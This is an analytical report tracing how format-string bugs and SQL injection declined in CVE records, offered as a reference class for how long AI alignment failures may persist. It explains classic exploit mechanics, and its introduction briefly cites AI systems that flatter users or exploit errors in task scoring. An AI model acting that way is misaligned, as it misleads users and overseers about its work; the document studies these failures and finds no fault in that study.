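# How Long Known Software Flaw Classes Took to Decline, and What That Suggests for AI Alignment

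## How to measure the time from a flaw class's discovery to its decline

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something the program's owner never meant to allow, such as reading other customers' data or taking control of the machine. An exploit is the code or sequence of inputs that takes advantage of the mistake. Most vulnerabilities repeat mistakes that programmers make independently in thousands of unrelated programs, and a flaw class is one such recurring kind of mistake. One example is symbolic-link following. A symbolic link is a file that redirects to another file, and a program that writes to a temporary file without checking whether it is a symbolic link may overwrite whatever file an attacker has pointed the link at.

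Researchers described many of the important flaw classes decades ago, and their later history is on record. Four have especially long histories: format-string bugs, in which a program treats a user's text as a printing template; SQL injection, in which a database runs a user's text as a command; cross-site request forgery, in which a hostile web page makes a visitor's browser send requests to another site; and memory corruption, in which a program reads or writes outside its own memory. Programmers kept making all four mistakes long after researchers explained them.

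AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, may face a similar delay. Researchers have described recurring failures, such as systems that flatter their users or exploit errors in a task's scoring, and these failures persist. One way to estimate how long they will last is to forecast from a reference class, which means collecting similar past cases, taking the spread of their outcomes as a first estimate, and only then adjusting for the details of the new case. A city planning a tunnel, for example, would check how long earlier tunnels took before trusting its own engineers' schedule. The method depends on how similar the cases are and how well their outcomes have been measured. Durations are harder to measure for flaw classes than for tunnels, because a tunnel opens on a known day and no comparable day marks a flaw class's decline.

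### Choosing a start and an end

Most of the evidence comes from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue run by the American non-profit MITRE. Each CVE record gives one vulnerability a number and a short description. MITRE also keeps a catalogue of flaw classes, Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), in which SQL injection, for example, is CWE-89. Analysts and software publishers assign CVE records to these classes. The US cybersecurity agency CISA maintains a much shorter list, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used.

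The time to decline can be measured from the first public description of the mistake, the first published working exploit, or the first use of the name under which people later search for the class. These dates may be years apart. The name is the least reliable starting point because it can come into use after the flaw is already known, which would start the clock too late. *Vulnerability types seen in CVE* (Christey, 2002), a first tally of 3,480 records by flaw type from MITRE's Steve Christey, had no row for SQL injection and counted it under "metachar", a type for unescaped special characters of all kinds. MITRE later gave SQL injection its own row and relabelled older records, partly by keyword search.

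Decline is vaguer than discovery. It can mean that the number of new CVE records falls, that the class makes up a smaller share of all records, that testers find the flaw in a smaller proportion of the applications they examine, or that attackers stop using it. These measures often do not move together, so a claim that a class "took ten years to go away" means little without a stated starting point and measure of decline.

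The date when someone first knows a remedy that removes the whole class divides the interval in two. The time from identification to that date is the fix lag, and the time from then until most software uses the remedy is the adoption lag. A mitigation makes a flaw harder to exploit without removing it, so it does not end the fix lag, although it may reduce attacks. A secure default is a setting or tool that is safe unless a developer deliberately opts out. It mostly shortens the adoption lag, because developers no longer have to learn about the flaw to avoid it.

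During the fix lag nobody knows what to do, whereas during the adoption lag a remedy exists but people have old code to rewrite, have never heard of the remedy, or don't think it is worth adopting. A software flaw class that spent most of its history in the adoption lag is therefore weak evidence about how long it will take to find a complete remedy for an AI failure that doesn't have one.

Some intervals have not ended. If researchers described a class 25 years ago and it has not yet declined, its interval is censored, which means that only its minimum length, 25 years, is known. Suppose two other classes declined after 5 and 10 years. The average for those two is 7.5 years. Counting the unfinished interval as 25 years raises the average to 13.3, which is still too low because that interval will be longer than 25 years. Leaving out censored intervals tends to make decline look faster than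 it was, because it excludes the classes that take longest to decline. Survival analysis, a branch of statistics that medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial, accounts for both finished and unfinished intervals.

### Two studies of the CVE records

MITRE's *Vulnerability Type Distributions in CVE*, which Christey and his colleague Robert Martin published in 2007, was the first large attempt to follow flaw classes through the catalogue. It covers 18,809 records from 2001 to 2006. MITRE's analysts had assigned each record a flaw type from a list, and Christey and Martin counted the records for 37 types in each year. The catalogue covers only distributed software, so it leaves out flaws in a bank's own website, for example. Christey and Martin estimated that it included about 80% of what the major mailing lists and vulnerability databases carried, with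 2003 as a likely exception. They also separately counted 4,893 records that operating-system vendors had mentioned in their advisories, as a sample of widely used software.

Three years later, in *Security Trend Analysis with CVE Topic Models*, Neuhaus and Zimmermann used a topic model to sort 39,393 records up to the end of 2009 automatically. A topic model is a statistical procedure that groups texts by the words that tend to occur together, with no categories fixed beforehand. They reduced each description to word stems, removed very common words, and had the model assign every remaining word to one of 40 topics. They then named the topics by hand and merged duplicates, which left 28.

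A record can belong to several topics at once. For example, one description of a flaw in a Unix password program was reduced to 18 words. The model assigned 12 of them to privilege escalation (gaining more rights than one should have), four to buffer overflow and two to unrelated topics. The record therefore counted as 67% privilege escalation, 22% buffer overflow and 11% error. Averaging these fractions over all of a year's records gives each topic's share for that year.

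To compare topics, Neuhaus and Zimmermann computed an average yearly change:

yearly change = (later share ÷ earlier share)^(1 ÷ number of years) − 1

The result is the constant yearly rate of change that would take the earlier share to the later one. A value of 0.1 means growth of 10% a year. The formula also works on counts, and two rows from MITRE's 2007 table show how much the result depends on whether we use shares or counts.

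| Year | All records | Symbolic-link following | Directory traversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1,432 | 64 (4.5%) | 127 (8.9%) |
| 2002 | 2,138 | 45 (2.1%) | 110 (5.1%) |
| 2003 | 1,190 | 42 (3.5%) | 34 (2.9%) |
| 2004 | 2,546 | 72 (2.8%) | 106 (4.2%) |
| 2005 | 4,559 | 87 (1.9%) | 196 (4.3%) |
| 2006 | 6,944 | 31 (0.4%) | 315 (4.5%) |

Symbolic-link flaws' share of the catalogue in 2006 was about a tenth of their share in 2001. The fifth root of that ratio is 0.63, so the share fell by about 37% a year (38% if calculated from the rounded percentages). The number of records fell from 64 to 31, a ratio of 0.48 with a fifth root of 0.865, or 13.5% a year. The two rates differ because the catalogue grew almost fivefold over the same period. For directory traversal, where an attacker uses ".." in a file name to reach files outside the permitted folder, the share fell by 13% a year while the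 count rose by 20% a year. Christey and Martin listed directory traversal among the types in noticeable decline.

The last year of the window matters as much. Had the table stopped in 2005, the count for symbolic links would have grown by 8% a year and only the share would have fallen, by 19%. Nearly all of the decline in the count belongs to a single year. Over the longer window from 2000 to 2009, Neuhaus and Zimmermann got a decline of 14.5% a year for the same kind of flaw. Their treatment of format strings has a similar wrinkle. The abstract has the class in steep decline, but the table of yearly changes has it growing by 1.9% a year since 2000 and shrinking by 23.1% in the final year. (The rounded yearly shares, 2% in 2000 and 1% in 2009, fit the abstract better.)

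Neuhaus and Zimmermann saw their results as broadly confirming MITRE's, by a method independent of MITRE's analysts. But they measured cross-site request forgery at 1.8% of records in 2006, where MITRE had 0.1%. Much of that 1.8% is probably other kinds of flaws, judging by their own check of the model's choices against the CWE labels in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the US government's annotated copy of CVE. The matching label appeared on 98% of the records the model assigned to SQL injection, 58% of those it assigned to symbolic links, and only 25% of those it assigned to cross-site request forgery.

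### Why reports can fall while the mistake persists

A CVE record exists because somebody looked for a flaw, found it and reported it. All three steps can change while programmers go on making the same mistakes at the same rate. Christey and Martin wrote that they could not tell whether reports of symbolic-link and directory-traversal flaws had declined because software was improving or because researchers had stopped investigating. They also recalled that at least one researcher at a Linux distribution had regularly looked for symbolic-link flaws in 2004 and 2005, the two years before the sudden drop. One person's change of interest might therefore account for much of the apparent decline in symbolic-link flaws.

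Researchers' interest can also raise a flaw class's record count. Integer overflows, in which a number grows past the largest value the program can store, made up barely 1% of all records in 2006 but ranked second in operating-system advisories. MITRE attributed this to expert researchers' interest in them, since experts tend to examine widely used software. The number of records can also differ sharply from prevalence in tests. Security consultants regularly found cross-site request forgery when clients paid them to test web applications, even while it hardly appeared in CVE.

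Beginners looking for flaws prefer easy targets. They can look for SQL injection just by typing a single quotation mark into a form, and by the mid-2000s the web was full of free applications by inexperienced programmers, some with hardly any users. A flaw in one of these applications counts as much in the catalogue as a flaw in Windows. Records of PHP remote file inclusion, which lets an attacker make a web server run code from elsewhere, rose from 96 in 2005 to 913 in 2006, and only two of the 913 came from operating-system advisories. A burst like that also lowers the share of every other class.

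Missing labels and unreliable dates add smaller errors. In 2003 nearly 20% of the records had no flaw type, compared with 0.2% in 2006, so each class's share for 2003 is probably too low. Neuhaus and Zimmermann found that 7.7% of all records had a disclosure date of 31 December, far more than expected by chance. They also saw the yearly total drop from 6,885 in 2006 to 4,446 in 2009 and suspected a backlog. A backlog would lower the count for the most recent year in any such series, so a decline that appears only in that year may not be real.

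### How the CWE Top 25 changed its labels

MITRE now publishes a yearly ranking of flaw classes, the CWE Top 25, and people often read a class's movement in it as a trend. According to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025), the ranking rests on 39,080 records from June 2024 to June 2025, and each class gets a score of

score = frequency × severity × 100

where frequency is the number of records in the class, rescaled so that the rarest class gets 0 and the most common gets 1, and severity is the average severity rating of those records, rescaled in the same way. The score is relative. If the most common class gains records, the frequency score of every class between the two extremes goes down, even where its own count has not moved. This was no idle possibility in 2025. Cross-site scripting, the flaw at the top of the list, gained more than 3,000 records that year.

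The larger disturbance was a change in labelling. In earlier years, MITRE's team converted every label to a simplified set of 130 classes, moving records from a narrow class to the nearest broader one in the set. In 2025 it used the original labels. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) reports that improper privilege management (CWE-269) had 219 records under the new method and would have had 633 under the old one. That class fell off the list, and SecurityWeek (2025) reported that three specific buffer-overflow classes entered the Top 25 while the general class for memory-buffer errors left it. These differences between the 2024 and 2025 lists largely reflect the new labelling, not a change in how common the flaws were.

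Organisations that publish many records can also distort the ranking. Software companies and other authorised organisations publish most records themselves, and they differ in how they label flaws. MITRE's team picked out 9,468 records with doubtful labels, used a language model to suggest better ones, and sent them to the 281 organisations responsible, which answered on 2,459. Of the unanswered records, 1,884 belonged to one organisation that often assigned both a specific class and its broader parent, so that one flaw counted twice. This was enough to shift the ranking, and MITRE's team deleted the parent labels.

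Counting attacks avoids some of this, but it brings back the question of what decline means, because the classes with the most catalogue entries are often not the ones that attackers use. In MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), cross-site request forgery ranks third with no entries in the KEV list, while operating-system command injection, which lets an attacker run commands on the machine, ranks ninth with 20. The KEV numbers are also so small that when MITRE ranks flaw classes by KEV entries, a difference of one record can change the order after tenth place (MITRE, 2025). CISA has kept the list only since 2021, too late to date any decline in the 2000s.

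### The surge of 2026

Raw counts of recorded flaws are hard to compare across decades. Submissions to CVE rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to NIST (2026), the US standards agency that runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD). With that much growth, a class's share of records could halve while its count rose by about 80%.

Then AI systems began to find flaws in bulk. New disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to figures from Google's threat researchers reported in *Google* (Greig, 2026). At that point, experts projected 96,000 records for the whole year. By mid-November the total had passed 100,000, which *Antallet sårbarheter har eksplodert* (Jørgenrud, 2026) put at more than double the 2025 figure. A flaw class whose share of the catalogue stayed the same would therefore have doubled its records, even though programmers may have made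 no more mistakes than before.

Attacks grew more slowly than published vulnerability records. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, relayed a comparison by Cisco's security researchers in which published records rose by 105% from a year earlier and additions to the KEV list rose by 37%. Microsoft's monthly release used to contain about 100 advisories. In October 2026 it contained 1,415, and attackers had exploited one of the flaws. The Cisco researchers attribute the surge to AI models working through old code and expect it to level off when the old code runs out.

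If they are right, the surge changes what the yearly count measures. A CVE record gives the date the flaw was disclosed, which may be twenty years after the programmer made the mistake. While people found flaws slowly, the count showed roughly how often programmers were still making each mistake. A search through old code finds mistakes that built up over many years, so a class that programmers have largely stopped producing could reach a record high in 2026.

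Under these conditions, shares are more reliable than counts, but they can still mislead. A class can lose share simply because AI tools are better at finding other kinds of flaw. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Google's researchers saw fewer low-risk flaws and more moderate-risk ones among the new disclosures, and that high-risk flaws rose from 131 in January to 350 in August. Many of the disclosures also came from a handful of vendors.

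The flaw-class labels are changing at the same time. NIST used to analyse every record in the NVD, and typically assigned a flaw class as it did so. According to SC Media, because of the volume of records, it now promptly analyses only vulnerabilities that are on the KEV list, in software the federal government uses, or in software that counts as critical, and it has set aside its backlog from before March 2026. For other records, the label will have to come from the publisher, but a third of the records in the data for the 2025 Top 25 had no publisher label.

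## Format-string bugs

Format-string bugs had the simplest remedy of the four flaw classes. Most programmers first heard of them in the summer of 2000, and within a few years a textbook was describing them as a disappearing problem. Whether the CVE records support that description depends on whether we use the class's share of the catalogue or its number of records.

### How printing text can expose memory

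Programs in the C language usually print text with a function called printf. Its first argument is a format string, a template in which directives beginning with a percent sign mark where printf should insert further values. A programmer who wants to print text that a user has typed can write either of these lines:

```c
printf(input);          /* unsafe */
printf("%s", input);    /* safe */
```

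Both lines print the same thing for ordinary text, but the first uses the user's text as the template. If that text contains the directive "%x", printf needs another value to insert, and C gives it no way to check whether the programmer supplied one. It prints whatever is in memory where the next argument would normally be, so the user sees a piece of the program's memory. The directive "%n" is worse because it writes to memory instead of printing. It stores the number of characters printed so far at an address that printf also takes from the next argument.

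In *Format String Attacks*, Newsham (2000) showed how an attacker combines the two. His test program had a variable with the value 1. When he gave the program the text "aaaa %x %x", it printed 1 and then 61616161, the numeric code for "aaaa", which showed that printf was reading his own text from memory as an argument. He then replaced the letters with the variable's address and ended the text with "%n". This changed the variable from 1 to 5, because printf had produced five characters before reaching "%n". Padding the output gave larger numbers, and four overlapping writes could produce any number. An attacker who can write any value to almost any address can usually take over the program.

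### From a crash to an attack

The flaw was first noticed as a reliability problem. Around 1989, researchers feeding random characters to Unix programs found that typing "!o%8f" crashed one version of the C shell, a program for entering commands. The shell searched for an earlier command beginning with "o%8f", found none, and passed an error message containing those characters to printf as the template. The researchers correctly identified the cause and suggested printing such messages with a simpler function that ignores directives. They warned that overflowing an input buffer could be a security hole, but gave no such warning about printf.

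The first public exploit came ten years later, on 20 September 1999, when Twillman (1999) published *Exploit for proftpd 1.2.0pre6*, an attack on the file-transfer server ProFTPD. It used "%n" to overwrite part of the number that identified the current user, after which anyone with an ordinary account could easily take full control of the machine. *FormatGuard* (Cowan, Barringer and colleagues, August 2001) reports that other people wrote a few similar exploits but didn't release them immediately. The class became widely known only in June 2000, when somebody published an exploit for WU-FTPD, another file-transfer server, and exploits for many other common programs followed. Bouchareine (2000) circulated an explanation, *Format bugs*, in July, and Newsham's paper came out in September.

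*Exploiting Format String Vulnerabilities* (scut, 2001) dates public knowledge of format-string bugs to June 1999 and recognition of their danger to June 2000. The first date is probably a few months too early, since Cowan and colleagues treated Twillman's find as the first known discovery. June 2000 is the fairest start for measuring how fast developers reacted, because few could have known about the danger before then. The mistakes themselves were much older. By scut's estimate, the flaw in WU-FTPD had been there for more than six years and one in the IRIX operating system's remote-login server for more than eight.

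Forecasts of the class's future made at the time were inaccurate. In *Format string attacks*, Bowman (2000) expected format-string bugs to become as common as buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory. CVE records from 2001 to 2006 include 317 format-string bugs and 2,361 buffer overflows. scut expected the class to contribute new vulnerabilities for another two or three years, but more were reported in 2005 than in any year from 2001 to 2004.

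### The remedies and their dates

C had always allowed the safe line in the example above, so a programmer who understood the flaw also knew how to remove it. The fix lag was practically zero, and almost all the time since June 2000 has been adoption lag. Programmers had to find the unsafe calls in old code and stop writing new ones, and that took time.

Tools for finding format-string bugs appeared almost at once. Alan DeKok released PScan, which searches C code for suspicious printf calls, on 7 July 2000, about two weeks after the WU-FTPD exploit. The free compiler GCC already had an undocumented setting that warned about any format string not written out in the code, but it also flagged plenty of legitimate code, such as programs that look up translated messages while running. Joseph Myers therefore wrote a narrower warning for the plain unsafe call, and by 2001 it was in a pre-release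 version of GCC. As Cowan and colleagues pointed out, developers didn't have to use these tools and could drop them if the false alarms became annoying.

Cowan and colleagues' FormatGuard did not need the developer's attention, although somebody still had to recompile each program. It was a modified version of glibc, the standard C library on Linux, that stopped a program if the template it passed to printf contained more directives than there were values to print. The team tested it against real exploits for eight programs, and it blocked six. One of the two it missed was for WU-FTPD, the program that had first drawn attention to these bugs, because its developers had written their own version of printf. About 70 of the roughly 500 software packages in the team's Linux system needed changes to work with FormatGuard. It slowed a program that printed heavily by only 1.3%.

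The other research tool of 2001 looked for the flaw before the program ran. In *Detecting Format String Vulnerabilities with Type Qualifiers*, Shankar, Talwar and colleagues (2001) extended C's type system, the rules that determine which kinds of value may go where. They labelled all data from outside the program "tainted", and their tool followed it through every assignment and function call and warned if it could end up as a template. The tool found several bugs they had not known about and gave few false alarms in almost all of the programs they tried.

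A more drastic idea was to remove "%n", since few programs need it and the worst attacks depend on it. Cowan and colleagues rejected this in 2001 because "%n" is in the C standard and some programs use it, so removing it would break too much software. Linux eventually adopted a narrower solution. If a developer turns on a protective compiler setting, glibc rejects "%n" when the template is in memory the program can modify, as a user's text normally is. In October 2006 a reader of the Linux news site LWN, commenting on MITRE's draft figures, wrote that format-string exploits had stopped working on Linux about two years earlier, or more recently on some distributions. Another reader added that some users still had to turn on the protection themselves and needed recent versions of GCC and glibc. Microsoft went further and disabled "%n" by default in the C library of Visual Studio 2005.

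These restrictions are only mitigations, because a user's text can still crash the program or reveal memory. Linux distributions later targeted the mistake itself by turning the compiler warning into an error, so a package containing the plain unsafe call no longer builds. Debian made this a default build setting in 2011, and Fedora did the same with version 21 in 2014. The warning existed in 2001, so it took 10 to 13 years to become a secure default in two major distributions.

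### Why the class was easy to remove

A format-string bug can occur only where a program calls printf or a related function, such as the one that writes to the system log. The plain case is also easy to recognise, and PScan looked for it by finding calls in which the template was the last argument and was not fixed text. A programmer can fix such a call by adding "%s" on the same line, which doesn't affect the rest of the program or change how ordinary text prints. O'Reilly's *Format String Exploits*, a chapter from the second edition of the textbook *Gray Hat Hacking*, similarly attributes the class's apparent decline to the errors being easy to spot and developers usually removing them quickly.

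scut made a stronger claim, that a good enough tool could find every format-string bug in a program's source code automatically. If it found none, there were none. For buffer overflows no such tool existed, and even experienced reviewers missed cases.

Programmers often write their own functions that pass text on to printf, and a search for unsafe printf calls will not find a mistake in a call to one of those functions. In WU-FTPD, for example, Shankar and colleagues showed that the server read a line from the network and passed it to a function called lreply, which used it as a format string in a different file. A simple search would miss this mistake, and so would a person reading one file at a time. Ordinary testing doesn't help much either, because many of the mistakes are in code that reports rare errors. Cowan and colleagues mention a flaw in PHP that appeared only when an administrator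 had switched on extra logging, which security-conscious administrators are the most likely to do.

Format-string bugs were relatively easy to remove, but a simple search could not find all of them. Those that remained after the first round of fixes were more likely to be hard to find this way.

### Falling share, rising count

MITRE's figures begin in 2001, after the first wave of discoveries. The table shows them for the whole catalogue and for just the records that operating-system vendors mentioned in their advisories.

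| Year | Format-string records | Share of all records | Format-string records in vendor advisories | Share of vendor-advisory records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 46 | 3.2% | 23 | 5.2% |
| 2002 | 39 | 1.8% | 10 | 1.5% |
| 2003 | 32 | 2.7% | 12 | 2.3% |
| 2004 | 62 | 2.4% | 21 | 2.8% |
| 2005 | 76 | 1.7% | 29 | 2.4% |
| 2006 | 62 | 0.9% | 19 | 1.5% |

By the yearly-change formula, the share of all records fell by 22.6% a year from 2001 to 2006, or by 22.4% if we start from the rounded percentages. Over the same years the number of records rose by 6.2% a year. As with directory traversal, the two rates differ because the catalogue was growing, in this period by 37.1% a year. Multiplying the change in share by that growth gives the change in the count:

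0.7741 × 1.3713 = 1.0615

Much of the catalogue's growth had little to do with C. Cross-site scripting, SQL injection and PHP remote file inclusion, which mostly affect web applications, went from 38 records in 2001 to 3,139 in 2006. With these three classes excluded, the share of format-string bugs falls by about half, from 3.3% to 1.6%, or about 13% a year. In the full catalogue, it falls by almost three-quarters.

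In the vendor advisories the count fell too, from 23 in 2001 to 19 in 2006, but all of that drop came between 2001 and 2002. From 2002 to 2006 the count nearly doubled, and the share was 1.5% in both years. The proportion of vendor records with too little detail to identify the flaw type also rose, from 12.4% in 2001 to 26.8% in 2006, and some of those may have been format-string bugs.

The counts also depend on where researchers looked. MITRE found more format-string bugs in open-source systems than in closed ones and suggested this was partly because anyone can search published source code for printf calls. In 2006, the advisories for closed systems outside the Unix family contained hardly any such bugs. MITRE could not explain why the difference was so large.

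Neuhaus and Zimmermann's figures run to 2009 but do not establish whether format-string bugs declined. The 23.1% decline they report from 2008 to 2009 covers one year and a class with about 1% of the records. Only 52% of the records that their model assigned to format strings had the matching label in the National Vulnerability Database. When they ran the model on only the part of each description that gives the cause of the flaw, the rounded share of format strings rose from 1% in 2008 to 2% in 2009.

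The paper's growth rate for format-string bugs, 1.9% a year since 2000, conflicts with their yearly shares, which were 2% or 3% from 2000 to 2005 and 1% from 2006 on. A share that rounds to 2% is at least 1.5%, and nine years of growth at 1.9% would bring it to at least 1.78%, which still rounds to 2%. The paper gives 1% for 2009, so an unusually low starting year does not explain the growth rate. Directory traversal has the same problem, with a growth rate of 1.9% a year even though its share fell from 6% to 4%. The most likely explanation is an error in the calculation, so the yearly shares are the better guide to the trend.

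### Format-string bugs in 2026

Format-string bugs have not disappeared. GCVE's *Use of Externally-Controlled Format String*, a page in a public vulnerability database, listed 556 records under the class's label, CWE-134, in October 2026. Even if all of them dated from 2007 or later, they would average about 28 a year, compared with 53 a year from 2001 to 2006. The yearly number of reports has therefore probably fallen, though many records carry no flaw class and so may be missing from the count. The class's share of all records has more clearly fallen. Even if all 556 had appeared in 2026, they would make up only about 0.6% of that year's records, a smaller share than in 2006.

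Most of the recent cases do limited damage. GCVE lists three from April and May 2026. In the text editor Notepad++, a malicious language pack could crash the program or leak some of its memory when the user ran a search. In Netatalk, a file server, a logged-in attacker could cause a minor disruption. The third case, in the text editor nano, is almost the same accident that crashed the C shell in 1989. If a directory's name contains printf directives, nano crashes when it tries to display the name in a status message. A search for printf calls would also miss this bug, because the function involved is nano's own, statusline. All three bugs are rated low or medium in severity, and CISA had recorded no exploitation of any of them when it assessed them.

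Network equipment has had more serious cases. In October 2024 CISA added CVE-2024-23113, a format-string flaw in Fortinet's firewall software, to the KEV list. It let an attacker run commands on the device over the network without logging in. Fortinet disclosed at least two other format-string flaws in its products in the spring of that year. A December 2025 record describes a format-string flaw in SOUND4 LinkAndShare, a product for radio transmitters. That flaw has a severity of 9.8 out of 10 and a public exploit.

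### The interval under each measure

| Measure | What happened | Interval from June 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of CVE records | About 1% or less from 2006 | About 6 years |
| Number of CVE records | Higher in 2006 than in 2001; probably lower later | More than 6 years, with no clear end date |
| Use in real attacks | At least one flaw in use in 2024 | At least 24 years until attacks stop |

Counting from Twillman's exploit adds nine months to each interval, and counting from the C shell crash adds about eleven years. The last row concerns the end of attacks rather than their decline. In 2001 Cowan and colleagues wrote that format-string bugs had overtaken buffer overflows as the most common kind of hole for breaking into machines remotely. That is clearly no longer true, but the KEV list started too late to show when it changed. None of these figures measure how often testers find the mistake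 in the programs they examine, so the interval by that measure is unknown.

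## SQL injection

SQL injection, like a format-string bug, happens when a program treats a user's text as instructions, and a programmer can usually fix it by rewriting one line. Format-string bugs had fallen to about 1% of CVE records by 2006, six years after most programmers first heard of them. But SQL injection was still second in MITRE's ranking in 2025, 27 years after its first known public description.

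### How a user's text becomes a command

SQL is the language in which programs give commands to most databases. Suppose a web page looks up phone numbers by name, and the program behind it builds each command by joining the visitor's text to some fixed text:

```
query = "SELECT * FROM phonetable WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
```

If the visitor types "Smith", the database receives this:

```sql
SELECT * FROM phonetable WHERE name = 'Smith'
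```

The quotation marks show where the name begins and ends. A visitor who types a quotation mark can therefore end the name early and continue with a command. If the visitor types "Smith' SELECT * FROM salaries --", the database receives this:

```sql
SELECT * FROM phonetable WHERE name = 'Smith' SELECT * FROM salaries --'
```

Some databases run this as two commands, and the second fetches everybody's salary. The two hyphens turn the rest of the line into a comment, so the leftover quotation mark causes no error. An attacker may be able to use other commands to change or delete data.

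A parameterized query avoids this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately:

```
query = "SELECT * FROM phonetable WHERE name = ?"
run(query, name)
```

The database works out the structure of the command while the question mark is still standing in for the name. Whatever the visitor typed then counts as a single value, so the text that fetched the salaries is now just an odd name that matches nobody. (Prompt injection, a similar flaw in AI language models, has no equally clean remedy.)

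### A remedy in the first description

The phone directory example is adapted from *NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities* by rain.forest.puppy (1998), published in the hacker magazine Phrack on 25 December 1998, the identification date used here. A colleague of the author had already reported the problem to Microsoft, whose database accepted several commands at once, and Microsoft had replied that it was not a problem. The article covers only Microsoft SQL Server 6.5, and rain.forest.puppy asks readers whether other databases are vulnerable too. It does not use the name "SQL injection". In a later advisory, *NT ODBC Remote Compromise*, Astley and Rain Forest Puppy still called the behaviour an "appension" feature.

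The article also explains why filtering the visitor's text is unreliable. One type of Microsoft query file doubled every quotation mark a visitor typed, which makes SQL read it as an ordinary character. This worked for names but not for phone numbers, because numbers have no quotation marks around them in SQL. An attacker could type a number followed by a command.

For programmers who had to build commands from text, rain.forest.puppy recommended doubling the quotation marks and checking that numbers contained only digits. But the best solution, according to the article, was to keep raw SQL out of web applications and have them call stored procedures (commands saved in the database), passing the visitor's text as parameters. This remedy existed for the one database known to be affected before the flaw became public, so the fix lag was practically zero and the whole interval since 1998 is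 adoption lag.

MySQL, the free database behind many small web applications, did not support parameterized queries (which it calls prepared statements) until 28 June 2004, according to CISA and the FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024). That was five and a half years after the Phrack article, and until then MySQL programmers had to rely on filtering. This delay still counts as adoption lag, because people knew the remedy but MySQL's developers had not yet built it in.

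Parameterized queries also leave a small gap, because a placeholder can stand for a value but not for a column name. When a visitor chooses which column to sort a list by, the programmer has to check the choice against a fixed list of allowed names instead. GCVE lists a critical flaw of this kind from February 2026, in the sorting clause of a query in the business software FacturaScripts.

### From 6 records to 944

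Reports of SQL injection were rare for several years. The table gives MITRE's counts for the whole catalogue and for the records that operating-system vendors mentioned in their advisories.

| Year | SQL injection records | Share of all records | Records in vendor advisories | Share of vendor-advisory records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 6 | 0.4% | 1 | 0.2% |
| 2002 | 38 | 1.8% | 4 | 0.6% |
| 2003 | 36 | 3.0% | 6 | 1.1% |
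| 2004 | 142 | 5.6% | 5 | 0.7% |
| 2005 | 588 | 12.9% | 11 | 0.9% |
| 2006 | 944 | 13.6% | 21 | 1.6% |

SQL injection's share of all records doubled every year on average. The starting figure is probably too low, because MITRE relabelled records using keyword searches, which would have missed early descriptions that used other words. Litchfield already called the flaw "all too common" in a 2001 paper for the Black Hat security conference, *Web Application Disassembly with ODBC Error Messages*, and blamed programmers' ignorance of it. But mislabelling can't explain much of the rise after 2004, because the name was well established by then.

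The number of SQL injection records more than quadrupled in 2005, the first full year in which MySQL had prepared statements, so the lack of a remedy in MySQL cannot explain the increase. Inexperienced programmers were writing more small web applications, and more people were testing them.

In 2006 SQL injection made up 1.6% of the vulnerability records in operating-system vendors' advisories and 16.3% of all other records. MITRE suggested that many programs these vendors support don't use a database or can't be reached from the web. The tenfold difference therefore doesn't prove that professional programmers avoided the mistake, since many of them may have had no opportunity to make it.

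SQL injection then became the most frequently reported flaw type. *Introducing "Insecure IT"* (Kuhn, Rossman and Liu, 2009) ranked it first for January to October 2008, ahead of cross-site scripting, with buffer overflows a distant third.

The first sign of a decline came a year later. Neuhaus and Zimmermann found that SQL injection's share of records fell by 39.6% from 2008 to 2009, though it grew by an average of 45.7% a year from 2000 to 2009. They treated the fall as a temporary dip and forecast that the class would remain strong and keep rising. They were right to be cautious, because the backlog they suspected in the 2009 records may account for some of the fall. A backlog can lower a class's share as well as its count if analysts deal with important software first, as MITRE's did in 2003, when the catalogue added few records. Flaws in obscure web applications would then be the last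 to be added.

### Simple flaws in more applications

Theodoor Scholte, Davide Balzarotti and Engin Kirda expected SQL injection reports to follow a bell curve, rising as people learned of the flaw and falling as developers adopted the remedy. In data up to 2009, they found the rise but no significant fall. Their total of 4,825 SQL injection records implies an average of about 1,020 a year from 2007 to 2009, compared with MITRE's 944 in 2006, although the two counting methods differed slightly.

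In *Quo Vadis?*, Scholte, Balzarotti and Kirda tested whether developers had fixed the easy flaws and researchers were now finding harder ones. They collected the published attack strings for 2,632 SQL injection and cross-site scripting flaws. They classed a SQL injection string as complex if it disguised its quotation marks or broke up keywords with comments to get past a filter. Most strings were simple in every year from 2005 to 2009, though the complex ones increased slightly. They concluded that most of the affected applications had no filter.

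The method probably overstates how simple the attacks were. Many reports gave only a web address with the placeholder "[SQL]" where the attacker's text would go, and such a string would count as simple even if a real attack needed a trick.

A second test avoids this weakness. In *Have things changed now?*, Scholte, Balzarotti and Kirda (2012) searched the CVE descriptions for two conditions that make an attack harder: the attacker needs an account, or the site must have switched off a PHP feature that escaped quotation marks automatically. Both conditions became slightly more common, but neither applied to more than 8% of SQL injection records in any year, so flaws that were harder to exploit had not replaced the easy ones.

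The number of vulnerable applications had grown, and most of them had a single report. The study also examined whether the flaws were moving from well-known applications to obscure ones. It counted an application as popular if it or its vendor had a Wikipedia article, which gave 328 popular and 2,693 unpopular applications with SQL injection flaws. The unpopular ones made up a growing proportion over time, but cross-site scripting showed no such shift.

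Some of the shift may come from how they measured popularity. An application released in 2009 had little time to get a Wikipedia article before the study, so recent applications would tend to look unpopular. But the same bias would affect cross-site scripting, where the proportion stayed roughly constant, so a real move towards obscure applications is the more likely explanation.

Scholte and colleagues traced 52 SQL injection flaws in the ten open-source applications with the most reports to the version that introduced each flaw. The first release contained 22 of them and later versions introduced the other 30, so programmers were still adding the mistake to established products. The flaws from first releases were discovered after two years on average, compared with 4.33 years for cross-site scripting, and nobody reported any in 2009. The researchers suggest that SQL injection flaws are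 easier to find and fix because an application accesses its database in relatively few places.

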